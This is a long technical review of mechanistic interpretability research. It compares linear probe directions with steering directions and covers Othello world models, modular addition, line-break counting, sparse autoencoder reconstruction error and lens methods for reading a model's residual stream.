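Xun also reports an ordering analysis in which reading came before writing in all 11 combinations. Xun defines these as combinations whose milestones occurred in the expected order, so the analysis was unlikely to find the reverse.

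### The size of the push and the meaning of the probe

The steering result depends on an edit whose size relative to the natural signal fell greatly over training. Xun measured the typical size (root mean square) of the stream vector's component along the probe direction. In the 12B model, it grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at step 143,000, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. The early pushes may have produced stream vectors that the model never encounters, and the late ones may have been too weak. Xun replies that stronger pushes had no more effect, but doesn't list the strengths tested. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also identifies the units of an edit as a reason steering can appear to fail.

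The largest average effect for any model and checkpoint was 0.016 on the scale of token scores. In the 6.9B and 12B models, a random push typically changed the answer margin by about 0.03, which changes the odds between two answers by about 3 per cent. So pushes of this size barely affect the answer, whatever their direction. Xun didn't test a push of the same length along the difference between the class means, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the direction was badly chosen or the edit was too weak.

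Xun concludes that the model writes the variable increasingly strongly along the probe direction, while later computation uses it less and less. The evidence is the effect of the push divided by the typical component along that direction. This ratio falls when the component grows, even if a push of length 1 has the same effect as before. The typical component also includes any constant offset shared by all inputs, so its growth may not reflect a stronger signal.

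The probes may have been detecting the wording of the prompts. At step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, they were nearly perfect while the 12B model was close to guessing. Xun describes the tasks as controlled contrasts between answer formats, so a prompt's wording may reveal its label. The residual stream contains the identity of the tokens from the start, and even an untrained transformer passes much of this information to later layers. Xun does not report training probes on an untrained model or testing them on prompts with new wording, either of which would show how much of the 0.990 came from such cues. If the probes do respond to wording, nothing about their direction suggests that pushing the stream along it would change the answer.

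The failure isn't limited to small models or single checkpoints. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested a direction from a logistic probe for how errors propagate in a model's written reasoning, adding it at strengths from −10 to 10. Across 11,556 generated texts, the direction's effects matched those of random directions. A single direction may have been too narrow. When the researchers used eight directions from a three-class probe, 14 of 57 examples in one group (about 25 per cent) changed, compared with at most 5 per cent for any single direction.

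### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested filters and patterns against each other, along with the directions in between. They used truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Their directions come from the formula

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ_W is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance counts. They then scale each direction to length 1.

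In the two-dimensional example, where the noise has a variance of 100, a tiny λ gives the filter (1, −1). When λ is 100, the average variance per dimension, the filter is proportional to (2, −1). When λ is 1,000, it is proportional to (11, −1), and as λ grows further, its direction approaches that of the pattern, (1, 0).

A stronger push steers the output more but also does more damage, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions' steering effects at equal levels of damage. They measured damage by how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

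For both concepts in all three models, probing worked best when λ was near the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. This ordering also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

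How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56 per cent better. That advantage seems to come mostly from using different kinds of text for probing and steering. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

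These directions come from a formula, but most researchers train a probe step by step. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that when a classifier's weights start near zero, its first training step points almost along the mean difference. A briefly trained or strongly regularised probe may therefore stay close to the pattern, while longer training lets it use the covariance. This could explain part of the disagreement between studies about whether probe directions steer.

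Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A filter (a read direction) and a pattern (a write direction) require different maps. If we multiply a stream's first coordinate by 10, a write of (1, 0) becomes (10, 0), but a read direction of (1, 0) must become (0.1, 0) to give the same result. A rotation changes both in the same way. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiving model's own above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this loss may come from the maps, and near-perfect AUROCs can hide differences between probes.

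### When probe directions do steer

Several studies report successful steering with probe directions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that pushing along probe directions for several internal states changes behaviour as predicted. A probe can also decode the audience's level of expertise, but pushing along that direction doesn't have the predicted effect. Probe directions sometimes work as well as mean-difference directions, as with Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction, which separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. In cases where the models had previously given an unstable wrong answer, steering with the mean difference raised the rate at which they declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points. The probe direction worked about as well in Qwen and Gemma.

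*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) is probably not a counterexample, although it looks like one. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text, and trained one probe for each of four kinds of conflict. Steering along the average of the four probe directions raised the study's success score to 0.530. Steering along the "IID mass-mean" direction, which separated the classes best, reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. That name usually refers to a mean difference corrected for covariance. Such a direction is a filter, so its poor steering would agree with Sadeghi and Becker's result. Averaging the four probes may have helped because each cancels different noise, so the noise-cancelling parts shrink in the average and the shared part remains.

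Steering also depends on the third direction, along which later components read. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identifies the directions in which a change to the stream can have the largest effect downstream, then trains probes that can use only those. With 128 such directions, median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, and the probes steered much better than unrestricted probes and often about as well as mean differences. Much of what made the unrestricted probes poor at steering therefore lay in directions that later computation hardly responds to.

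*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) focuses on one component that reads the residual stream, the unembedding. It approximates the effect of adding a direction by passing that direction through the final normalisation and the unembedding. Adding the difference between class means then works for concepts that line up with the output, including refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It fails where the model encodes the concept nonlinearly. In that case the difference doesn't line up with the output, although nonlinear methods might still extract the concept.

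Adding a fixed vector also works only to the extent that one direction suits every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests this with steering vectors computed as the mean difference between pairs of examples. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were clearly separated along the mean difference. For example, if half of the pairs differ by (1, 2) and half by (1, −2), the mean is (1, 0), which matches neither difference.

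### Which features in a probe move the answer

A direction may work as a whole even when the largest terms in its reading are misleading. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and examined a probe for the truth of factual statements. The probe's AUROC was 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to split the probe's reading into a sum. Each term is a feature's activation multiplied by its weight, the dot product of the probe direction and the feature's direction.

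Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features once by the size of their weights and once by how much a small change in each feature shifts the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top-16 lists share only two features. The top-200 lists share 22, which is a small overlap but well above the 2.4 or so expected by chance. They then removed 16 features at a time from the stream and counted how often the model's answer changed.

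| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by weight and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest response to small changes | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The weights alone are a poor guide because they don't show whether a feature is active. A feature with a weight of 0.9 that never activates contributes nothing to the probe's reading, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes 2. The set in the top row accounts for both weight and activation. Tiwari and colleagues chose it to reproduce the probe's readings, without any information about the model's answers, yet removing it changed the most answers. This result supports probes more than the paper's title suggests.

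Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction affects behaviour. This is less surprising given that the researchers obtained it by regressing the stream vectors on the statements' labels, which gives a pattern. A logistic probe predicts labels from the vectors, which gives a filter. They excluded a logistic probe because its most heavily weighted features depended too much on the strength of regularisation. With the strongest regularisation, its top 30 features barely overlapped with those of the unregularised version, although its accuracy stayed at 0.98 or above.

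In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the changed answers don't mean that the model became honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### Chameleon and BAGEL

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report that intervening on a readable direction changes behavior in one model but not in another. They studied Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, which both process images as well as text. For each model, they computed the direction as the difference between the average representations of text and of images. They then removed the residual stream's component along this direction while the model answered text-only questions.

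In Chameleon, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about following a route and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. A classifier given only the component along this direction distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly. BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and for generating images. The same kind of classifier, applied to the direction for the understanding path, reached an accuracy of 0.729, well above the accuracy for random directions. But removing part of that component didn't harm spatial questions more than logical ones.

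Several details weaken this contrast. The classifier distinguishes between tasks with very different vocabularies, and one given the full vector was perfect or nearly perfect in both models. In Chameleon's early layers, the chosen direction was at most about one standard deviation better than random directions at separating the tasks. Chameleon also answered only 42 per cent of the route questions correctly before the removal. These questions have just two possible answers, so part of the fall to 14 per cent may come from invalid answers.

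For BAGEL, "not a handle" means that the damage from removing the direction wasn't selective. The direction is close to the one along which BAGEL's stream vectors vary most, and removing such a direction disturbs many computations. The model may well use the direction for spatial questions, among other things.

Qwen3-VL-8B is a clearer example of how a direction can be poor at distinguishing tasks but still affect the model's answers. At layer 8, the direction between text and images distinguished route questions from logical ones with an accuracy of only 0.540, whereas random directions averaged 0.825. Yet removing it lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points and left a logical task almost unchanged. Choosing directions by how well they separate the tasks would have ruled out the one with the largest known effect.

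Even in Chameleon, the direction works only for removal. Adding a small multiple of it to every token's stream vector lowered accuracy on both tasks by 4.7 points, and adding more lowered it further. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses how the component varies from token to token. Attention could explain this. Suppose a head's attention scores depend on the component, which is 3 at one token and 1 at another. Adding 5 to both gives 8 and 6. Ignoring normalisation, the softmax gives the same attention weights, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Removing the component makes both values zero, which eliminates the difference.

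### What a failed push shows

When a push along a probe direction fails, the probe may still be reading the variable perfectly, as the weights (1, −1) do in the example. The failure is evidence against using the weights to locate the variable in the stream or to change it. Researchers also can't use the same probe to check their steering, because a push along its weights always raises its output, whether or not anything in the model responds.

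The failure is much weaker evidence about the model. Before concluding that the model ignores a variable, researchers should at least try pushing along the difference between the class means, by about the natural gap between the classes, and show that the same kind of push works for some other variable. If this push fails too, components that read the variable linearly at that point either make no difference to the output or have a backup. But the model may still use a nonlinear code. In the same-sign code for grammatical number, the singular and plural vectors have the same average, so there is no mean difference to add.

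Researchers may also be measuring the wrong behaviour. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model must recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. A push along the "harmful" direction could therefore produce more refusals and fewer harmful answers. Someone who counted only harmful answers would think the push had failed or backfired, even though the model used the direction as its name implies.

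Even a direction that the model uses may not be enough to correct its errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studies medical questions on which probes can detect that a model is failing. Removing the detected information with LEACE caused a loss of 3.6 percentage points, and random removals didn't, which suggests that the model uses something along those directions. But adding a fixed vector didn't correct the failures. A signal that the model is about to make a mistake doesn't contain the right diagnosis, which varies from patient to patient.

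Successful steering can also mislead, especially near the output. Adding the unembedding's direction for "yes" at the last layer makes "yes" more likely in any model, regardless of the question or whether the model has computed an answer. To show that a direction represents the truth of a statement, researchers need to add it at an earlier layer and find that it makes "yes" more likely when the question asks whether the statement is true, and "no" more likely when the question asks whether it is false.

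## Internal codes that do not follow human categories

A probe may fail only because researchers chose a slightly different variable from the one the model represents. In one well-known case, researchers concluded from such a failure that a model's code was nonlinear. A year later, others changed the labels and found a linear code in the same model.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, such as "E3", and did not include the board or the rules. On new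 games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5 had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Small MLP probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

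They then tested whether the model uses this representation. They adjusted the stream by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, and repeated this at each later layer. They compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the model's top predictions and counted wrong and missing moves. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

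Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were 99.6 per cent accurate with these labels, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the "black"/"white" labels and the "mine"/"yours" labels. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc is black when t and m have the same sign. This is the same-sign code from the grammatical number example, which no linear probe can read. The original linear probes did about as well as a probe that recognises empty squares and picks colours at random for the rest. About 47 per cent of squares have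 a disc, so that probe would have an error rate of 23.5 per cent.

The relative labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players, so the model can use one set of weights on every turn. With "black" and "white", it would need two versions of the rule.

Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the stream at every layer to turn an opponent's disc there into the player's own. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Probe directions often steer poorly, but these worked when the researchers edited enough layers.

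Li and colleagues' edits had worked almost as well, even though they had described the code wrongly. The gradient of an MLP probe depends on the current stream vector, so when an edit turns a square black, the gradient can point towards "mine" if black is about to move and towards "yours" if white is. Their experiment therefore showed that the model uses the board, but not how it encodes it. A fixed vector can't adapt to whose turn it is, so successful edits with one are much better evidence that later layers read ownership along one direction. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits the relative code and doesn't depend on a probe.

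Nanda and colleagues also found an unexpected variable that tracks which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting its direction for one flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

Later work has largely confirmed the linear code. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the accuracy of linear probes with the relative labels rises from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last, and that linear probes also succeed on a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) finds further evidence for a learned board layout in seven types of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

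But the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough. The model still uses the board at this stage, since editing it late in the game reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on defining world models, cites other studies in which the Othello model relied partly on brittle heuristics.

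### Adding by going round a circle

The code that small transformers learn for modular addition is less familiar than "mine" and "yours", which any Othello player can understand. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value called the modulus, like hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with a modulus of 113, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 − 113 = 13.

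*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how trained networks do modular addition. The networks convert each number into a rotation, combine the two rotations, and output the number whose rotation matches the result.

In arithmetic modulo 12, 8 + 7 = 3. A clock places consecutive numbers 30 degrees apart, but a network can also place them 150 degrees apart. The number 8 is then at 1,200 degrees, which is three full turns plus 120 degrees, and 7 is at 1,050 degrees, which is two full turns plus 330 degrees. The embeddings hold the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.5, 0.87) for 8 and (0.87, −0.5) for 7.

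The network now needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. School trigonometry gives them as products of the numbers it already has:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.5)(0.87) − (0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (0.87)(0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The result, (0, 1), is at an angle of 90 degrees. Products are nonlinear, so this step needs the network's nonlinear parts. The last step is linear. Each possible answer has a vector on the same circle, and its score is the dot product of that vector with (0, 1). The answer 3 has an angle of 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90, so it scores 1. The answers 8 and 10 are each 30 degrees away, so they score 0.87.

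That margin is small, and with a modulus of 113 it would be about 0.0015. Adding the ordinary clock as a second circle widens it. If the network adds the scores from both circles, 3 gets 2, while 8 and 10 get 0 because they are 150 degrees from 3 on the ordinary clock. The best wrong answers, 1 and 5, get 1. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers in the original study used between three and eight frequencies, each corresponding to one such circle.

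A researcher who probed these vectors for the size of a number would find no direction along which the numbers increase steadily. Going round the 150-degree circle in steps of 30 degrees, they come in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, and so on. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had to look for frequencies instead, and they confirmed the algorithm by ablating the network's activity at particular frequencies.

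The frequencies a network uses depend partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies simple two-layer networks, finds that the random initial weights determine which frequencies survive training. A person who knows the algorithm can still look for the circles in a new network, but that network may not use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms.

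### Counting characters in a line

Researchers trained those networks on a single artificial task, but a commercial language model uses a similar method. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings. The model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and compare this with the length of earlier lines.

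Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching, but made little progress. They say in a footnote that they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A learned dictionary of features, similar to an SAE's, helped more. Ten of its features each responded to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, which suggested that each covered part of a continuous curve.

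The researchers averaged the residual stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, a little like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe still predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985, so from the probe alone the researchers could easily have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

Representing the character count on a curve lets the model compare it with the line width. If the model stored the count i and the width k along the same straight line, the attention score (a dot product) would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing as the line gets longer. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, and that an attention head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees. With a width of 50 (100 degrees), the score peaks when the count is 45, because 90 + 10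 = 100. The same head detects when five characters remain for any other width.

The heads that Gurnee and colleagues found do much the same with the more complicated curve. In the stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices are applied, the best-matching pairs have a cosine of nearly 1, with a small offset between the count and the width. One head's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model uses several such heads with different offsets.

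To test the interpretation, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. At three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average for another. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered whether the model broke the line. Ablating that part greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break.

The helix is a simplification, however, and captures only part of what the model uses to count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits an idealised helix to a model's character counts. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix explains only 18 per cent of the variance, and ablating it does little harm except on longer lines. Fine-tuning a model to match the helix left an average line-break error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on the task itself.

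### Legible after translation

In all these cases, the model's variables differ from the labels that people would try first, but people can still say what the variables stand for, so Claim D is false for this content. The effort this takes varies widely. Translating "mine" into "black" requires only knowing whose turn it is, whereas decoding the line-break code took a team of researchers, a dictionary of ten million features and an analysis of many attention heads.

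Whether a code counts as linear also depends on which variable people consider natural. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which the model needs to calculate gravity. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to probe for.

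The translations depended on labelled examples, which are often unavailable. A short program can compute the exact Othello board, the remainder of a sum or the number of characters in a line, so the researchers could label as many examples as they liked once they knew which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues say that their geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time, and that it is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to apply to more complex concepts. If a model tracks a feature of legal judgments that nobody has defined, researchers can't label examples of it to train a probe.

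### The part that sparse autoencoders miss

SAEs don't need labels, so researchers use them to estimate how much of the stream they can break down into separate features. The usual measure of what is left over is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is a stream vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, x̄ is the average stream vector, and E is the average over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average vector gives an FVU of 1. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of statistics for an SAE with 16,384 features, lists an explained variance of 0.75, so a quarter of the variance is unexplained.

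Such figures can greatly overstate how well an SAE reconstructs the stream. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that extreme values in a few coordinates of the stream put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which raises its score. If the direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variance and the SAE leaves 2 per cent of the total unexplained, all of that error falls in the remaining 10 per cent, so the SAE misses a fifth of the variance outside that direction.

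Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs missed 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction, depending on the model. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs missed 33 per cent of this variance despite explaining 99.96 per cent of the total. Training the SAEs with the dominant direction removed reduced this error by a third in Qwen but by less than 5 per cent in the other models tested. The problem also affects *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a widely used collection of SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. There, the fraction of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall figure.

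Part of the remainder is due to the tools. Delisle and Tan used fairly small dictionaries, with four times as many features as the stream has dimensions and 64 active features per token. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) finds that SAEs trained on text from a single domain explain about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general-purpose SAEs of the first Gemma Scope collection.

Larger dictionaries may not remove all of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map that predicts this error from the original stream vector. The map accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active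 features. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well, and their features were harder to interpret.

The constant remainder might mean that some of the stream doesn't break down into a few directions at a time. Earlier researchers had suggested that the remainder might be closer to noise, in which case there would be nothing to decipher. Engels and colleagues don't establish which explanation is right, and they inferred that the remainder is constant by extrapolating from the dictionary sizes they had.

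### Whether the remainder affects predictions

To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers replace the stream vector with the SAE's reconstruction during a run and measure the increase in loss. They often report it as a score, for which *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the formula

recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

where L is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero its loss when the vector is set to zero. For the Gemma SAE on Neuronpedia, the values are 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44, which gives 1 − 0.11/9.50, or 0.99. So the SAE misses a quarter of the variance and yet recovers 99 per cent of the model's performance.

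The score sounds better than it is because its scale starts from a model with no knowledge. A loss of 12.44 is about what the model would get by giving equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss rises by 0.11 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10 per cent. The average rise can also be small despite serious damage in rare cases. If the loss rose by 5 nats at one position in a hundred and nowhere else, the average would rise by only 0.05.

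The part of the stream that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct carries information that the model uses. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of this error each raise the loss in proportion to their size. They also describe a dispute over whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that these errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length, but later work found no such difference when it compared them with changes in the direction from one real stream vector to another.

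But the size of the part that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves unexplained does not reliably show how important that part is. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs after subtracting the part of the stream that a linear map can predict. These SAEs explain less variance than ordinary ones but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. Their unexplained variance had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with mistakes about the direction in which several features together would move the output. *ScopeSAE* reports cases where replacing the original vector with its reconstruction lowers the next-token loss by about 0.2 nats.

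An SAE can "explain" variance without making it understandable to a person. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of a GPT-2 SAE by how much removing each one raised the loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Which features seem important therefore depends partly on the training run. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of the SAE at random values. In one version, random projections determine when each feature is active, yet about 30 per cent of the features still receive an automatic interpretability score above 0.7.

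The illegible share of the residual stream may be larger or smaller than the share of variance that an SAE misses. It may be larger because nobody can correctly name some of the features in the part the SAE explains, and smaller because a better tool might make sense of some of the rest. For example, the Othello board would have looked partly unreadable to anyone who had only a linear probe for black and white.

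### The codes nobody has deciphered

Published successes don't show what fraction of a model's internal codes researchers have deciphered, because they publish a code once they have worked out what it means. Twenty deciphered codes could be twenty out of 25 or out of 25,000, and the papers would look the same. Papers rarely give failed attempts more than a sentence. Gurnee and colleagues report their unsuccessful probes in a footnote to a successful result. If they had stopped after those probes, the line-break code would probably be missing from the literature.

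The choice of tasks adds to this bias. Othello and modular addition have exact rules, and even tiny language models can learn to break lines. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that their findings may be so clear because the model does the task well. The encoding may be much messier for things that models handle less well or that people have no exact definition for.

A better estimate would require researchers to choose what to decipher before they know whether they can. They could draw stream directions at random, giving more weight to those with a larger effect on the loss, and spend a fixed amount of time on each. They would accept a proposed meaning only if it correctly predicted the result of a new intervention, and they would also report the directions they could not decipher. If the directions came from an SAE, the estimate would cover only the features the SAE had learned. Directions drawn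 without an SAE might each mix several features, and people would then fail to name them even if every feature had a simple meaning.

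## The part of the stream that can be read as words

A language model's unembedding maps stream vectors to words. Researchers can also apply it to stream vectors from earlier layers, using a kind of method they call a lens. Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled examples, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which variable to look for. But its ranked list of tokens is only as accurate as its assumption about how the direction for a word changes between that layer and the last.

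### Three lenses

Let x be the stream vector after layer ℓ, U the unembedding and norm the final normalisation. The three main lenses compute these token scores:

logit lens: s = Uᵀ norm(x)

tuned lens: s = Uᵀ norm(Aₗx + bₗ)

Jacobian lens: s = Uᵀ norm(Jₗx)

The logit lens assumes that a word has the same direction in every layer. This is reasonable near the output, where few additions are still to come, but less so further back. The tuned lens lets directions change by a linear map Aₗ and an offset bₗ, which researchers train for each layer so that the scores match the model's final output. The Jacobian lens also assumes a linear change, but takes the map from the model's own derivatives:

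Jₗ = E[∂x_final,t′ / ∂xₗ,t]

The matrix in brackets describes how a small change in the layer-ℓ stream vector at position t changes the final stream vector at position t′. E is the average over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and many texts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic paper on which Nanda commented. They averaged over 1,000 texts.

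In a simplified example, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and the stream has two dimensions. The unembedding maps (1, 0) to "spider", (−1, 0) to "of" and (0, 1) to "eight". A middle layer encodes the spider as (−1, 0), and later layers, averaged over many texts, turn a change along (−1, 0) into a change along (1, 0). Leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens returns "of", which is meaningless here. The Jacobian lens multiplies the vector by Jₗ to get (1, 0) and returns "spider". The tuned lens may return "eight", because if such vectors usually come before "eight" in its training text, the map that best predicts the output sends (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

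Gurnee and colleagues saw this difference on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, where the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output. Nanda explains that a regression picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including the results of later computation, while a derivative measures the effect of a push too small to set off that computation. Averaging over texts also helps, because a push towards "spider" makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs but not in most other texts.

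The logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers. According to Nanda, most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage comes from counting later tokens, since a version restricted to a single token does only slightly better than the logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the derivatives are largest where t and t′ are equal, which it interprets as short-range prediction, and at a few particular positions, which it interprets as a few concepts with later effects.

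### Swapping one word for another

Apart from normalisation, a token's score under the Jacobian lens is the dot product of the stream vector x with the token's lens vector, vₜ = Jₗᵀuₜ, where uₜ is the token's column in the unembedding. There are more tokens than stream dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can produce practically any stream vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the vectors that a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with non-negative weights. For any stream vector, an algorithm searches for the closest such combination. That combination is the vector's J-space part, and the rest is its remainder.

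To test whether the model uses lens vectors, the researchers swap the strengths of two of them and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. For example, if the lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap changes the stream vector from (5, 1, 7) to (1, 5, 7).

In one experiment, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the item it was about to name for one outside its ten most likely answers, and counted the swap as a success if the new item reached the top five. They then repeated the experiment with concept vectors they had obtained without the lens, by recording the stream vector after a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. With 16 lens vectors, the J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance (its squared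 length).

In a second experiment, the swapped word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" while the model was answering the question about legs, its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps made the expected answer the most likely in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

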